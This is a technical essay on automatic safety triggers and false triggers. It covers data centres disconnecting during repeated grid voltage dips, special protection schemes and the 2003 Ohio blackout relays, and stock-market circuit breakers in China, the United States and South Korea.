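Texas has had similar losses, partly from cryptocurrency mines. Gravois (2025), an engineer at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reported that large electronic loads connected since 2022 had cut their consumption immediately when the voltage dipped. Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* reports that some of the mines did this when operators expected them to stay fully connected. ERCOT's count of such events has risen since 2023, and NERC recorded two data-centre losses above 1,000 MW in 2025, according to POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*.

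### The South Australian precedent

A limit on repeated dips had already contributed to a statewide blackout in South Australia. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes brought down transmission lines there, and the faults caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) reconstructed what followed in its final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017).

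The state's wind turbines could ride through any one of these dips, but many had a preset limit on how many they would tolerate within two minutes. As the dips accumulated, nine wind farms cut their output by 456 MW, about a quarter of the state's demand, in less than seven seconds. The power line from neighbouring Victoria made up the difference until its protection system disconnected it. South Australia then had far too little generation, the frequency fell too fast for load shedding to stop it, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

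AEMO had not known about the limit because the simulation models the wind farms had supplied did not include it. Operators changed the settings soon afterwards, and AEMO concluded that the same number of dips would no longer cause the same result. At least some of the limits had therefore been stricter than the turbines needed.

The Virginia data centres also coped with each dip but left the grid because of the number of dips. South Australia lost generation that its small grid could not replace, whereas Virginia lost demand on one of the largest grids in the world, which made a collapse in frequency unlikely. The voltage still rose, because voltage depends on local conditions. PJM's good outcomes so far owe a lot to the size of its grid and are weak evidence of how safe the rule is.

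### Why the rule reappeared on the customer side

Data-centre designers also had to protect expensive equipment from a supply that kept dipping, and they arrived at a rule similar to the Australian one. Nothing suggests that they copied it. The rule is easy to overlook because a test with a single dip does not trigger it, and a planner whose model does not count dips will predict that the site stays connected.

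Australia's remedy applied to wind farms, and much of the later work on ride-through also concerned generators. After the July 2026 event, Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, noted that wind and solar plants had once disconnected during minor disturbances because of their owners' settings, according to PJM Inside Lines. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres, which were customers rather than generators.

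Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine, offers another reason. Designers developed data centres' protection when the industry was too small to affect the grid. Companies then reused the same designs from one campus to the next, so many sites reacted alike. Savalia argues that the mistake was failing to coordinate the settings with each other or with the utilities' reclosing, and that no individual setting was wrong.

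This account of the 2024 event is convincing, but it only partly excuses the industry for the later ones. NERC published its explanation in January 2025, a month before the second event and 18 months before the third.

### What each side has to protect

A data centre has to serve its users first, and it also has to protect its equipment. For its owner, in Savalia's words, "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". The formula in Section 1 shows why such an owner will choose a sensitive trigger. If avoiding a shutdown is worth 1,000 times what an unnecessary transfer costs the site (again an invented number), transferring is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real outage exceeds about 0.1%.

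Suppose that each unnecessary transfer also costs the rest of the grid 50 times what it costs the site. If the owner had to pay for that, the threshold would rise to about 5%. But the owner does not pay, and could not easily estimate the amount, because it depends on how many others leave at the same moment, as it did for the portfolio insurers in 1987.

The grid needs ride-through because faults are routine and clearing them always causes a voltage dip. If a cleared fault also removes thousands of megawatts of demand, operators must deal with a second disturbance. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC notes that such losses happen within seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response.

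The same article by Savalia lists the drawbacks of riding through for data centres: disturbances reach further into the building, owners have to share their settings and fault records, and some equipment needs new firmware or a redesign that takes years. Some existing sites cannot ride through at all. Savalia still wants the industry to drop the counting rules and, in return, wants utilities to publish the reclosing practice on lines that serve data centres, which cannot coordinate their settings with a reclosing sequence they have not seen. This seems a fair exchange, and publishing the practice would cost utilities very little.

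NERC warns that large blocks of demand could cause a new disturbance if they all reconnect to the grid at once. A latch that a person must release prevents automatic reconnection, but it leaves the timing to many separate site managers. Neither automatic nor manual reconnection is safe unless someone coordinates it with the grid operator.

### The rules so far

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). "Computational load" is the regulators' term for data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The alert lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. These include collecting these customers' UPS settings, studying what happens if many of the customers disconnect at the same time, and working with them to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows. Grid companies had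 to report on their progress, but they face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, then issued orders to both PJM and NERC. In June, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) required PJM to defend or amend its terms of service, partly because they contained no ride-through requirements for large customers. In July, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file its first mandatory standards for computational loads, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for further ones.

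NERC (2026) opened draft standards for comment until 18 September, including one on protection coordination and disturbance monitoring. Wharton says this first phase will not set a minimum for voltage or frequency ride-through, but expects one in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

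PJM has moved faster on ride-through. After the July event, David Souder, its head of system operations, called the pattern "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, is the most detailed version of its plan. It would require a site to stay connected for at least 0.25 seconds when voltage is below half of normal, and for longer when the dip is shallower. The site would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds after the voltage recovers. It would also have to keep drawing power as before when voltage is between 90% and 110% of normal, which would prevent a second wave of departures after a moderate rise in voltage.

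The longest dip in July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, about a quarter of the time PJM's draft sets for a single dip. A limit on the length of single dips would therefore not have stopped sites from disconnecting under the counting rule, and the draft deals with counting separately. It says a site may not leave the grid merely because a certain number of dips has occurred. If a site's equipment has to count dips, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six in 90 seconds.

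Two utilities in PJM's region have requirements of their own, which Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, summarise. They differ a good deal:

| Requirement | Repeated dips a site must ride through | Would it have kept a site on the grid on 10 July 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power | At least two in a row | No, the site could leave at the third |
| Dominion | At least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each | Yes |
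| PJM's September draft | Any number, or six in 90 seconds if the equipment requires a count | Yes |

The weakness of PJM's fallback of six dips in 90 seconds is that it fits the July 2024 sequence almost exactly. If a storm damaged two lines with the same reclosing pattern, nearby sites could see up to twelve dips in that time. The Australian wind farms reached their limit in a storm that damaged several lines. The exception for equipment limitations also deserves scrutiny, because those wind farms were able to change their settings so soon.

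PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November and asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites of 50 MW or more would have to comply before they connect, and existing sites would have a year to comply, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM expects the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

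Texas is more lenient towards existing sites. Its ride-through rule took effect on 1 August 2026, but Egan and Choi note that it exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, among others. The exemption spares owners an expensive refit, but it means the rule does not cover the sites whose behaviour prompted it.

Smaller sites may also escape registration. In April NERC proposed to register computational loads of 20 MW or more (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*), but by August the draft threshold had risen to 50 MW. The higher threshold spares many small operators the paperwork, but a hundred 40 MW sites with the same setting could together drop as much load as the grid lost in July 2026, and none would have to register.

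## Special protection schemes and the guard against false triggers on the grid

The data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid under settings that each owner had chosen for its own site. Grid operators also install automatic responses that serve the grid as a whole. These include special protection schemes, the planned automatic actions that EPRI considered as a last resort against high voltage. North American engineers call them remedial action schemes. *Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation* (Malmer, Rolander and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these schemes, which are meant to keep the power system stable, from ordinary protection, which is meant to prevent damage to equipment.

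Special protection schemes are meant to prevent disturbances on the grid by disconnecting working power stations or paying customers. If a scheme operates by accident, it can cause the kind of disturbance it was meant to prevent.

### The parts of a scheme

A power station might send up to 900 MW to a city over two lines, each able to carry 500 MW. If one line trips at full output, the other has to carry all 900 MW and soon overheats. Without a third line or an automatic scheme, the operator would have to hold the station to 500 MW at all times.

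A scheme for this station would have four parts: arming, detection, logic and action. All four appear in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the North American standard PRC-012. An operator or a computer arms the scheme, making it ready to act, when the combined flow on the two lines exceeds 500 MW, because below that level either line can carry the full flow alone. Contacts on the circuit breakers show when a line has opened, and a relay can confirm it by checking that the current has dropped almost to zero. The logic, which may consist of a few wired relays or an industrial computer, then selects an action based on the event and the current power flow. Here, it sends a signal that trips a 400 MW generator and leaves 500 MW on the surviving line.

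The scheme lets the station run at 900 MW, but the grid now depends on the scheme. If it fails to act when the station is at full output, the second line overloads.

### Named events and measured conditions

The scheme in this example is event-based, meaning that a particular event (the loss of either line) triggers it. Engineers simulate a list of events beforehand and store the right action for each. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *An Accurate and Fast Start-up Scheme for Power System Real-time Emergency Control*, point out that these schemes are fast but can handle only the events that somebody anticipated.

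A response-based scheme, most commonly load shedding, acts on measurements such as frequency or voltage, whatever caused them to change. It can act in an unforeseen emergency, but because these measurements are a proxy for the underlying problem, it is more likely to trigger falsely or respond in a way that does not fit it.

One way to reduce this risk is to measure something closer to the danger itself. After a short circuit, some generators run slightly fast, and the grid slows them by drawing more power than their turbines supply. Yang and colleagues compare this braking with the excess speed that remains. If Δ*P* is turbine power minus electrical output and Δ*ω* is the excess speed, their scheme starts the emergency action when

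Δ*P*/Δ*ω* now − Δ*P*/Δ*ω* at the previous measurement > 0

Δ*P* is negative while the grid is braking the generators, so a rising ratio means the braking is weakening relative to the speed still to be removed. The generators are then on course to lose synchronism, and the scheme can act before they do. The scheme worked in simulations of two test grids, but this is weaker evidence than a record in service.

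### What Nordic operators use and what they fear

Practice varies considerably between neighbouring Nordic countries. The researchers counted all measures against the same problem as one scheme, so each operator's load shedding counts once.

| Grid operator | Number of schemes | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Statnett (Norway) | More than 100 | Preventing overloads on particular lines and corridors |
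| Svenska kraftnät (Sweden) | 10 to 100 | Connecting more generation, mainly wind farms |
| Energinet (Denmark) | 10 to 100 | Raising capacity on particular sections of the grid |
| Landsnet (Iceland) | 10 to 100 | Control based on synchronised measurements across the country |
| Fingrid (Finland) | Fewer than 10 | Discussion has only started |

Special protection schemes are attractive largely for economic reasons. Malmer and colleagues estimated what remedial actions were worth to the Nordic electricity market by multiplying the capacity they added at each bottleneck by the market value of one more megawatt there. In one hour of November 2024, 250 MW of extra capacity in northern Norway was worth about €7,300. The total for November and December was at least €11.5 million, including at least €10 million from Statnett's actions. The public data do not separate automatic schemes from manual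 measures, so the schemes' share is unknown.

Svenska kraftnät and Fingrid told Malmer and colleagues that they feared old protection schemes would stay in place while the grid changed, and would then either fail to act or act for no reason. Fingrid is dismantling one in northern Finland that no longer suits the system. E.ON, which runs regional networks in Sweden, does not want schemes in the meshed part of its grid for now, because two of them might act on the same disturbance in an order nobody had planned.

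Poor documentation makes this worse. An operator may hesitate to remove a scheme that nobody fully understands, in case it turns out to be vital.

### A false trigger in Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Distance relays, which are ordinary line protection rather than a special protection scheme, spread the blackout, but any response-based trigger can make the same error.

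A distance relay divides the voltage at its end of a line by the current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. A line has a roughly fixed impedance per kilometre, so during a short circuit the apparent impedance indicates how far away the fault is. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes three zones. The first covers 80% of the line, and the relay trips at once if the fault is there. The second reaches slightly beyond the far end and has a short delay. The third reaches much further and normally waits one or two seconds, because it is a backup in case the protection nearer to the fault fails.

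Heavy load at low voltage also makes the quotient small. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a relay's third zone extends to 80 ohms on a line rated at 2,000 amperes:

| Condition | Voltage to earth | Current | Apparent impedance | Does the relay trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 200 kV | 1,000 A | 200 ohms | No |
| Full rated load | 200 kV | 2,000 A | 100 ohms | No |
| 20% overload at low voltage | 180 kV | 2,400 A | 75 ohms | Yes |
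| Distant short circuit | 150 kV | 2,000 A | 75 ohms | Yes |

Real relays also use the angle between voltage and current, which usually distinguishes load from short circuits. A large flow of reactive power shifts that angle towards the one typical of a short circuit.

These conditions combined on the Sammis–Star line in Ohio. Earlier that afternoon, three other 345 kV lines had sagged into trees and tripped on real short circuits. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had failed, and for a long time its operators did not know which lines they had lost. At 16:05:55 a smaller line tripped, which pushed Sammis–Star above 120% of its rating. The voltage at one end was about 91% of normal, and the reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. Two seconds later the line's third-zone relay tripped it, although there was no short circuit. The task force wrote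 that the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

Each lost line left more power for the remaining lines to carry. Another thirteen important lines tripped in the next five minutes on third-zone relays, or on second-zone relays that engineers had set to reach as far. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations.

These trips were false triggers even though some of the lines were badly overloaded, because the third zone is there to clear short circuits, and an overloaded line can usually stay in service for a while. One smaller line in the area had carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. The task force thought the others might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut load. It concluded that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause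 it.

FirstEnergy also had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell too low, though some utilities elsewhere did. According to the task force's modelling, dropping 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators could have done this by hand only if they had understood their situation, and they did not.

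### The relay-loading rule

On 12 February 2008 NERC's board approved a standard to stop relays from tripping lines merely because of heavy load. A later version, *PRC-023-6*, gives owners 13 ways to comply. Under the first, the relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for the loading duration nearest four hours. The owner has to check this at 85% of normal voltage and an angle of 30 degrees between voltage and current.

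At that test point the apparent impedance is about 57% (0.85/1.5) of its value at rated current and normal voltage. On Sammis–Star it had fallen to roughly 76% (0.91/1.2). So a relay that met the rule would probably not have tripped, though the phase angle also matters.

The rule reduces the relay's reach. In the example above, the relay could no longer reach beyond 57 ohms at the test angle, so if it used only the size of the reading, it would miss the short circuit at 75 ohms. Engineers can recover some of the lost reach by extending the zone at the angles typical of short circuits. On many high-voltage lines, they had already dropped the third zone before 2003, which removes this false trigger but leaves the backup to other equipment.

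### Voting between channels

False triggers can also come from broken equipment, such as a faulty sensor or noise on a communication link. The usual defence is to install several channels and let them vote. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of giving a false signal when there is no emergency and a 1% chance of missing a real one, and that the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false trigger | Chance of a missed trigger |
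|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels is enough | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two channels must agree | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two of three channels must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

With two channels, a designer can only trade one error for the other. A third channel reduces both. For a false trigger, at least two of the three must err together, which has a probability of

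3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The calculation for a missed trigger is the same.

These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently, which is hard to achieve in a substation. Three sensors that share a battery or a communication link can all fail at once, so NERC's guidance calls for redundant schemes to draw their power from separately protected circuits.

Redundant relays, even when perfectly wired, do not protect against a flaw in the rule they share. Three healthy relays on Sammis–Star would have measured the same voltage and current, and all would have called for a trip. If there is a 0.5% chance of a condition that makes every channel wrongly call for a trip, two-of-three voting gives a false trigger about 0.53% of the time. Requiring three of five channels lowers this only to about 0.50%, because almost all of the remaining risk lies in the shared rule. More frequency relays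 would not have helped in Spain either, where the remedy was wrong even though the reading was correct.

A second measurement of a different kind can prevent false triggers that copies of the first measurement cannot. The low-voltage inhibit in Section 1, for example, guards against false triggers from coasting motors. But someone has to anticipate the confusing condition before they can add such a check.

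### Delays, arming and the size of the action

A time delay filters out conditions that pass quickly, such as the voltage dips in Virginia, but does little against one that persists. The third-zone relays in Ohio normally had a delay of a second or two, and the overload was still there when the delay ended. A longer delay would have given people more time, but it would also have left a real short circuit on the grid for longer.

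Arming limits the hours in which a false signal can do harm. If the station in the earlier example exceeds 500 MW only 5% of the time, a false signal at a random moment has a 1 in 20 chance of tripping the generator. The benefit is smaller if false signals are more common when the grid is under stress, because the scheme is also likely to be armed then.

Operators can also arm a scheme by mistake or fail to arm one when it is needed. According to Malmer and colleagues, Statnett changes the settings of its schemes about 2,000 times a year, often by hand. If staff got one change in a thousand wrong (an invented rate), they would make about two such mistakes a year. Statnett considers the workload a problem and wants to automate more of it rather than reduce the number of schemes.

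Designers can also limit how much a scheme disconnects, but this conflicts with making sure that it disconnects enough. Suppose a scheme must shed 300 MW of load. Its owner could arm four blocks of 100 MW, so that the scheme still works if one block fails to trip. An accidental operation would then cut off 400 MW. If demand in each block later grew to 130 MW, it would cut off 520 MW, even though nobody had changed the scheme. NERC's guidance accepts this kind of over-arming in place of duplicate equipment, as long as tripping the full amount does no other harm to the grid. It gives load growth as one reason to check again that this condition is met.

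### What the North American standard requires

FERC described NERC's earlier standards for reviewing these schemes as "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable, according to Henneberg and Erwin in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. The current version has applied since 1 January 2021.

Under PRC-012, the owner of a new or altered scheme needs approval from the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area. Planners must then re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years, with two main tests. In the first, a single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by accident. The grid must remain stable without cascading failures, and voltages and line loadings must stay within their limits. In the second, a single component fails during an event that the scheme should respond to, and the grid must still perform as well as the rules require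 for that event.

Two-of-three voting can pass both tests, provided the channels share no vital part. A scheme that either of two channels can trigger passes the first test only if its accidental action doesn't harm the grid. A scheme that needs both channels to agree must have some other backup to pass the second.

Schemes that cannot cause widespread trouble, whether they trigger falsely or fail to trigger, are classed as "limited impact" under the standard and are exempt from both tests. Schemes for extreme events, such as the loss of far more equipment than planners normally assume, must pass the test for false triggers but are effectively exempt from the test for missed ones, because no performance requirement exists for those events. For the worst emergencies, the standard is therefore stricter about false triggers than about missed ones, although Malmer and colleagues report that a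 missed trigger is generally worse. This is defensible because a scheme can operate accidentally on any day, while the extreme event it is meant for may never happen.

The treatment of settings is harder to defend. An owner needs a new review to add a line to the scheme's logic, but not to change the arming level from 500 to 450 MW. Many misoperations come from wrong settings, so even a small change like this should get at least a brief independent check.

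Recent misoperation rates give a rough idea of how reliable grid protection is in general. The rate was 4.3% on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, and nearly 6% for 2024 in the region of MRO, another of NERC's regional bodies. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen calls the MRO figure the region's lowest in six years and projects a similar one for 2025. These rates are a poor guide to special protection schemes, which are custom-built and seldom alike.

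PRC-012 improves on these statistics in one respect by requiring a review of the scheme's effects. Within 120 days of any operation or failure to operate, the owner must help establish whether grid conditions properly triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it was effective, and whether it had any unintended or adverse effect. A response unsuited to the event would pass the first two checks and fail one of the others, and the owner would then have six months to submit a plan to correct it.

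The reviews required before an event, however, cover only the emergencies on the scheme's list, its interactions with other protection, and the malfunction of single components. They do not require anyone to examine how a fully working scheme would respond to a real emergency of another kind. Functional tests, due every six years or every twelve for limited-impact schemes, confirm only that the scheme carries out its logic correctly.

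## Market-wide trading halts in China, the United States and South Korea

Traders may sell early because they expect a trading halt, so a market-wide halt can affect the fall in prices that triggers it. This makes it harder to judge than an automatic scheme on a power grid, where the prospect of one relay tripping does not make others trip early.

### What a halt is for

During a steep fall, a trader often can't tell whether others are selling because of news or only because prices are falling. A fifteen-minute trading halt gives traders time to read the news and ask around.

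A halt may also bring in buyers. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) argues that people who think shares are cheap may still stay away in a crash because they don't know what price they will pay. An exchange can reduce that risk by halting trading, collecting orders and then reopening with a single-price auction.

Third, investors can use the time to find collateral. Suppose a fund holds share-index futures worth $100 million against a deposit of $10 million. An 8% fall uses up $8 million of the deposit, and the fund's broker demands more cash. If the cash doesn't arrive, the broker sells the futures, which pushes prices down further. A halt gives the fund time to transfer cash, but also stops it from raising cash by selling shares. So a halt helps investors who have cash elsewhere more than those whose money is all in the market.

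### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the feared rush to sell before a halt. Subrahmanyam (1994) gave the theoretical argument for it in a model with two trading periods. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, summarises the model. Some traders have to sell, for example because they need cash. Without a halt they would spread their sales over both periods, but if the price is close to a halt threshold, they bring sales forward.

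A simplified version shows when this pays. A trader has *Q* shares to sell, some now and the rest later. Selling *x* shares at once pushes the price down and costs the trader *λx*², so the cheapest plan in an open market is to sell half each time. Let *π* be the chance of a halt before the second sale, and *c* the cost of each share the trader is then stuck with. The expected cost is

*λx*² + (1 − *π*)*λ*(*Q* − *x*)² + *πc*(*Q* − *x*)

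It is lowest when the trader sells this many shares now (or all of them, if the formula gives more than *Q*):

*x* = [2*λQ*(1 − *π*) + *πc*] / [2*λ*(2 − *π*)]

This is more than half of *Q* only if *c* is greater than *λQ*, the cost of selling one more share under the even plan. With 100 shares and *λ* = 0.01, that cut-off is $1 a share:

| Chance of a halt before the second sale | Shares sold now if being stuck costs $3 each | Shares sold now if being stuck costs $0.50 each |
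|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 61 | 47 |
| 50% | 83 | 42 |

If being stuck during a halt is expensive, the rush to sell can make a halt more likely, which leads to more selling. A 20% chance of a halt leads each trader to sell 61 shares now instead of 50. The extra selling may raise the chance to 50%, and each trader then wants to sell 83. If being stuck costs little, traders sell more slowly and there is no magnet effect.

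The argument therefore holds only if traders can choose when to sell, can see the threshold coming, and would be harmed by waiting out the halt. A 15-minute pause does most investors little harm, but a closure until the next morning can do a great deal, especially to anyone who owes money that day. The argument also fails if buyers step in to profit from the rushed sales.

Borrowing makes the effect stronger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which optimistic investors buy shares with borrowed money, which is safe only while they can sell. They cut their holdings as the threshold approaches, so prices become more volatile near it. The daily price range still gets smaller, so a regulator who looked only at that range would see an improvement.

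### China, 4 to 7 January 2016

Chinese shares crashed in the summer of 2015. The CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% in three months. Regulators responded with a rule for market-wide trading halts, which took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% up or down from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the rest of the day.

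Both thresholds went off on the first trading day under the rule. They went off again three days later:

| Event | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

Chinese shares normally traded from 9:30 a.m. to 3:00 p.m. with a lunch break. On 7 January investors could trade for about 13 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the trading-halt rule from 8 January, after it had been in force for four trading days.

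When trading resumed after the first halt, conditions were those that make a magnet effect most likely. A further fall of only two percentage points would trigger the second halt, and investors who had not sold by then would have to wait until the next day.

But a second closure was fairly likely even if nobody rushed. If the index moves like a random walk with steady volatility, and half the trading day is left when the market reopens, the chance of a further fall of *g* percentage points is

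2 × Φ(−*g* / (*σ*√0.5))

where *σ* is the typical size of a day's move and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The US thresholds of 7% and 13% leave a gap of six points instead of two:

| Typical daily move (*σ*) | Chance of another 2 points (China) | Chance of another 6 points (US) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 2.5% | 26% | 0.07% |
| 4% | 48% | 3% |

The lower rows are the relevant ones, because days when an index has already fallen 5% are rarely calm. In 2015 the CSI 300 moved more than 5% from the previous day's close 33 times, 25 of them downward. A 5% threshold was therefore low enough to be triggered by falls that were ordinary for a turbulent year, and with the next threshold so close, a pause could easily lead to a closure.

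Volatility explains the speed of the fall less well. Even with typical daily moves of 4%, the random walk gives only about a 0.2% chance of falling two more percentage points in six minutes. The chance rises to about 9% if investors' views can change as fast during the halt as during trading, with orders piling up until the market reopens. Prices move more sharply in real crashes than in a random walk, so these figures don't prove that anyone rushed to sell before the closure, but they leave some of the speed unexplained.

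### Did a magnet effect occur in China?

Jian and colleagues used second-by-second prices of share-index futures from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016 to test how the index's distance from the trading-halt threshold affected later futures prices. As the index approached the threshold, further falls became no more likely and volatility stayed about the same. But sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely, even after the researchers allowed for volatility, recent returns and how easy it was to trade.

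They also examined a period when the rule was not in force but the index moved far enough to have triggered it. In that period, the distance to where the threshold would have been made no significant difference to the chance of a jump. Before the halts, traders' demand for immediate trades rose while the supply of standing orders did not, as would be expected if traders were rushing to get out.

This is the best evidence for a magnet effect in China, but it comes from only two crashes. The thousands of second-by-second observations cover two mornings and an afternoon, so they don't amount to thousands of independent tests. Jian and colleagues also go too far in writing that no major economic news arrived in those days, leaving the rule as the main difference. Investors had reasons to sell that were unrelated to the threshold. On the morning of 7 January, China's central bank set the official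 value of the yuan 0.5% lower, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire the next day.

Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion from minute-by-minute data for 2015. They used an autoregression, which predicts each minute's value from the ones just before it, to test whether the index tended to keep moving in the same direction once it was between 5% and 7% from the previous close. They found no significant tendency, and argued that China still needed a halt.

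China had no market-wide trading halt in 2015, so traders had no reason to sell early to avoid one. The test measures whether large falls usually continued on their own, and they did not. That makes the two rapid closures in January 2016 look more unusual, so if anything, the result mildly supports the magnet effect.

Jian and colleagues cite several other studies that found a magnet effect and several that did not, most of them about price limits on single shares. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), one of the few studies of a market-wide halt, found that trading on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997 was consistent with a magnet effect. SEC staff had called the evidence from that episode mixed.

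Some traders in China probably rushed to sell, particularly after the market reopened, but how much of the fall they caused is unknown. The case against the Chinese thresholds holds either way, because thresholds two percentage points apart would have often closed such a volatile market.

### The United States, March 2020

The US rule had been in force for years before the S&P 500 first reached its 7% threshold on 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The index reached that threshold again on 12, 16 and 18 March, but did not reach the second threshold on any of the four days.

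The first three halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came after one second. Traders therefore had hardly any time to see the threshold approaching and sell before the market reached it. Index futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5% on those mornings, so some investors had been waiting to sell when the market opened. Only the halt on 18 March, just before 1 p.m., followed hours of share trading in which a magnet effect could have built up.

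A working group of exchanges and other market firms reviewed the four days in a 2021 report. It found no significant sign of a magnet effect and concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The group recommended keeping the thresholds and the length of the halt, and the SEC made the rule permanent in 2022.

The group's members run or use the markets they reviewed, so a more independent check would be welcome. Its finding on the magnet effect is still plausible, because the theory predicts little rush to trade before a 15-minute pause when the next threshold is six points away. For the same reason, the finding is a poor guide to how traders would behave as a fall neared 20%, the US threshold that closes the market for the day.

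### South Korea in 2026

South Korea provides many more halts to study. The Korea Exchange stops its main market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the market's index, has stayed at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. A ten-minute single-price auction follows (문, *4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카*, 2026). Trading stops again at 15%, and the market closes for the day at 20% (NewsTomato, *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째*, 2026). The gap between the first two thresholds is seven percentage points, much wider than China's.

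The exchange used this rule six times between December 1998 and the end of 2025, and nine times in 2026 by 29 July. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the tenth halt of the year came on 6 November, three minutes after the opening. News reports up to 4 December mention no eleventh. The index fell 5.01% on 4 December, well short of the threshold, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026).

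The exchange also has a rule, known in Korea as the "sidecar", to pause program trading, in which computers buy or sell whole baskets of shares. If futures on the KOSPI 200 index rise or fall by 5% or more and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program orders in the same direction for five minutes. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, notes that ordinary orders and futures trading continue. The rule aims to stop a sharp move in futures from spreading to shares through program trading.

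The exchange applied the brake to the main market only three times in 2025, according to 박 (2026), in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*. In July 2026 the brake went off on 14 of 20 trading days. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, reports that the count for the year had reached 49 by 23 September, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports at least four more by 4 December, including on two sessions in a row in November.

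The Korean triggers are percentages, so a rising index doesn't make them easier to hit, as it did with the points-based US trigger of 1997. Rising volatility does. The current rules for the brake date from 2001. Im points out that a brief gap between futures and share prices, or one large program order, can set off the brake just as a real threat to the market can. It was activated 14 times in 20 days, so many of the activations were probably false triggers.

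The 8% halts are harder to classify. A one-day fall of 8% is large, but it doesn't show that buyers are running out. On 4 December, when only the brake was triggered, South Korean institutions bought a net 463 billion won of shares while foreign and individual investors sold. Similar figures for the minutes before each halt would be better evidence of whether it was needed than the size of the fall.

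On 28 and 29 July the brake on program selling was triggered first and a full market halt followed, which critics took as proof that the brake doesn't work. Lee reports their argument that orders build up during the five-minute stop and reach the market together afterwards, and that investors rush to trade before the brake applies. The first point is reasonable, but neither day shows whether it is right, because the market might have been halted on both days even without the brake. By 29 July the exchange had stopped program selling 23 times and halted the whole market nine times, so most of the stops on program selling did not lead to a full halt.

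On 6 November the two measures came in reverse order. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the full halt began at 9:03 and that the exchange stopped program selling at 9:34, shortly after trading had resumed. The milder measure doesn't always come first, even if designers might expect it to.

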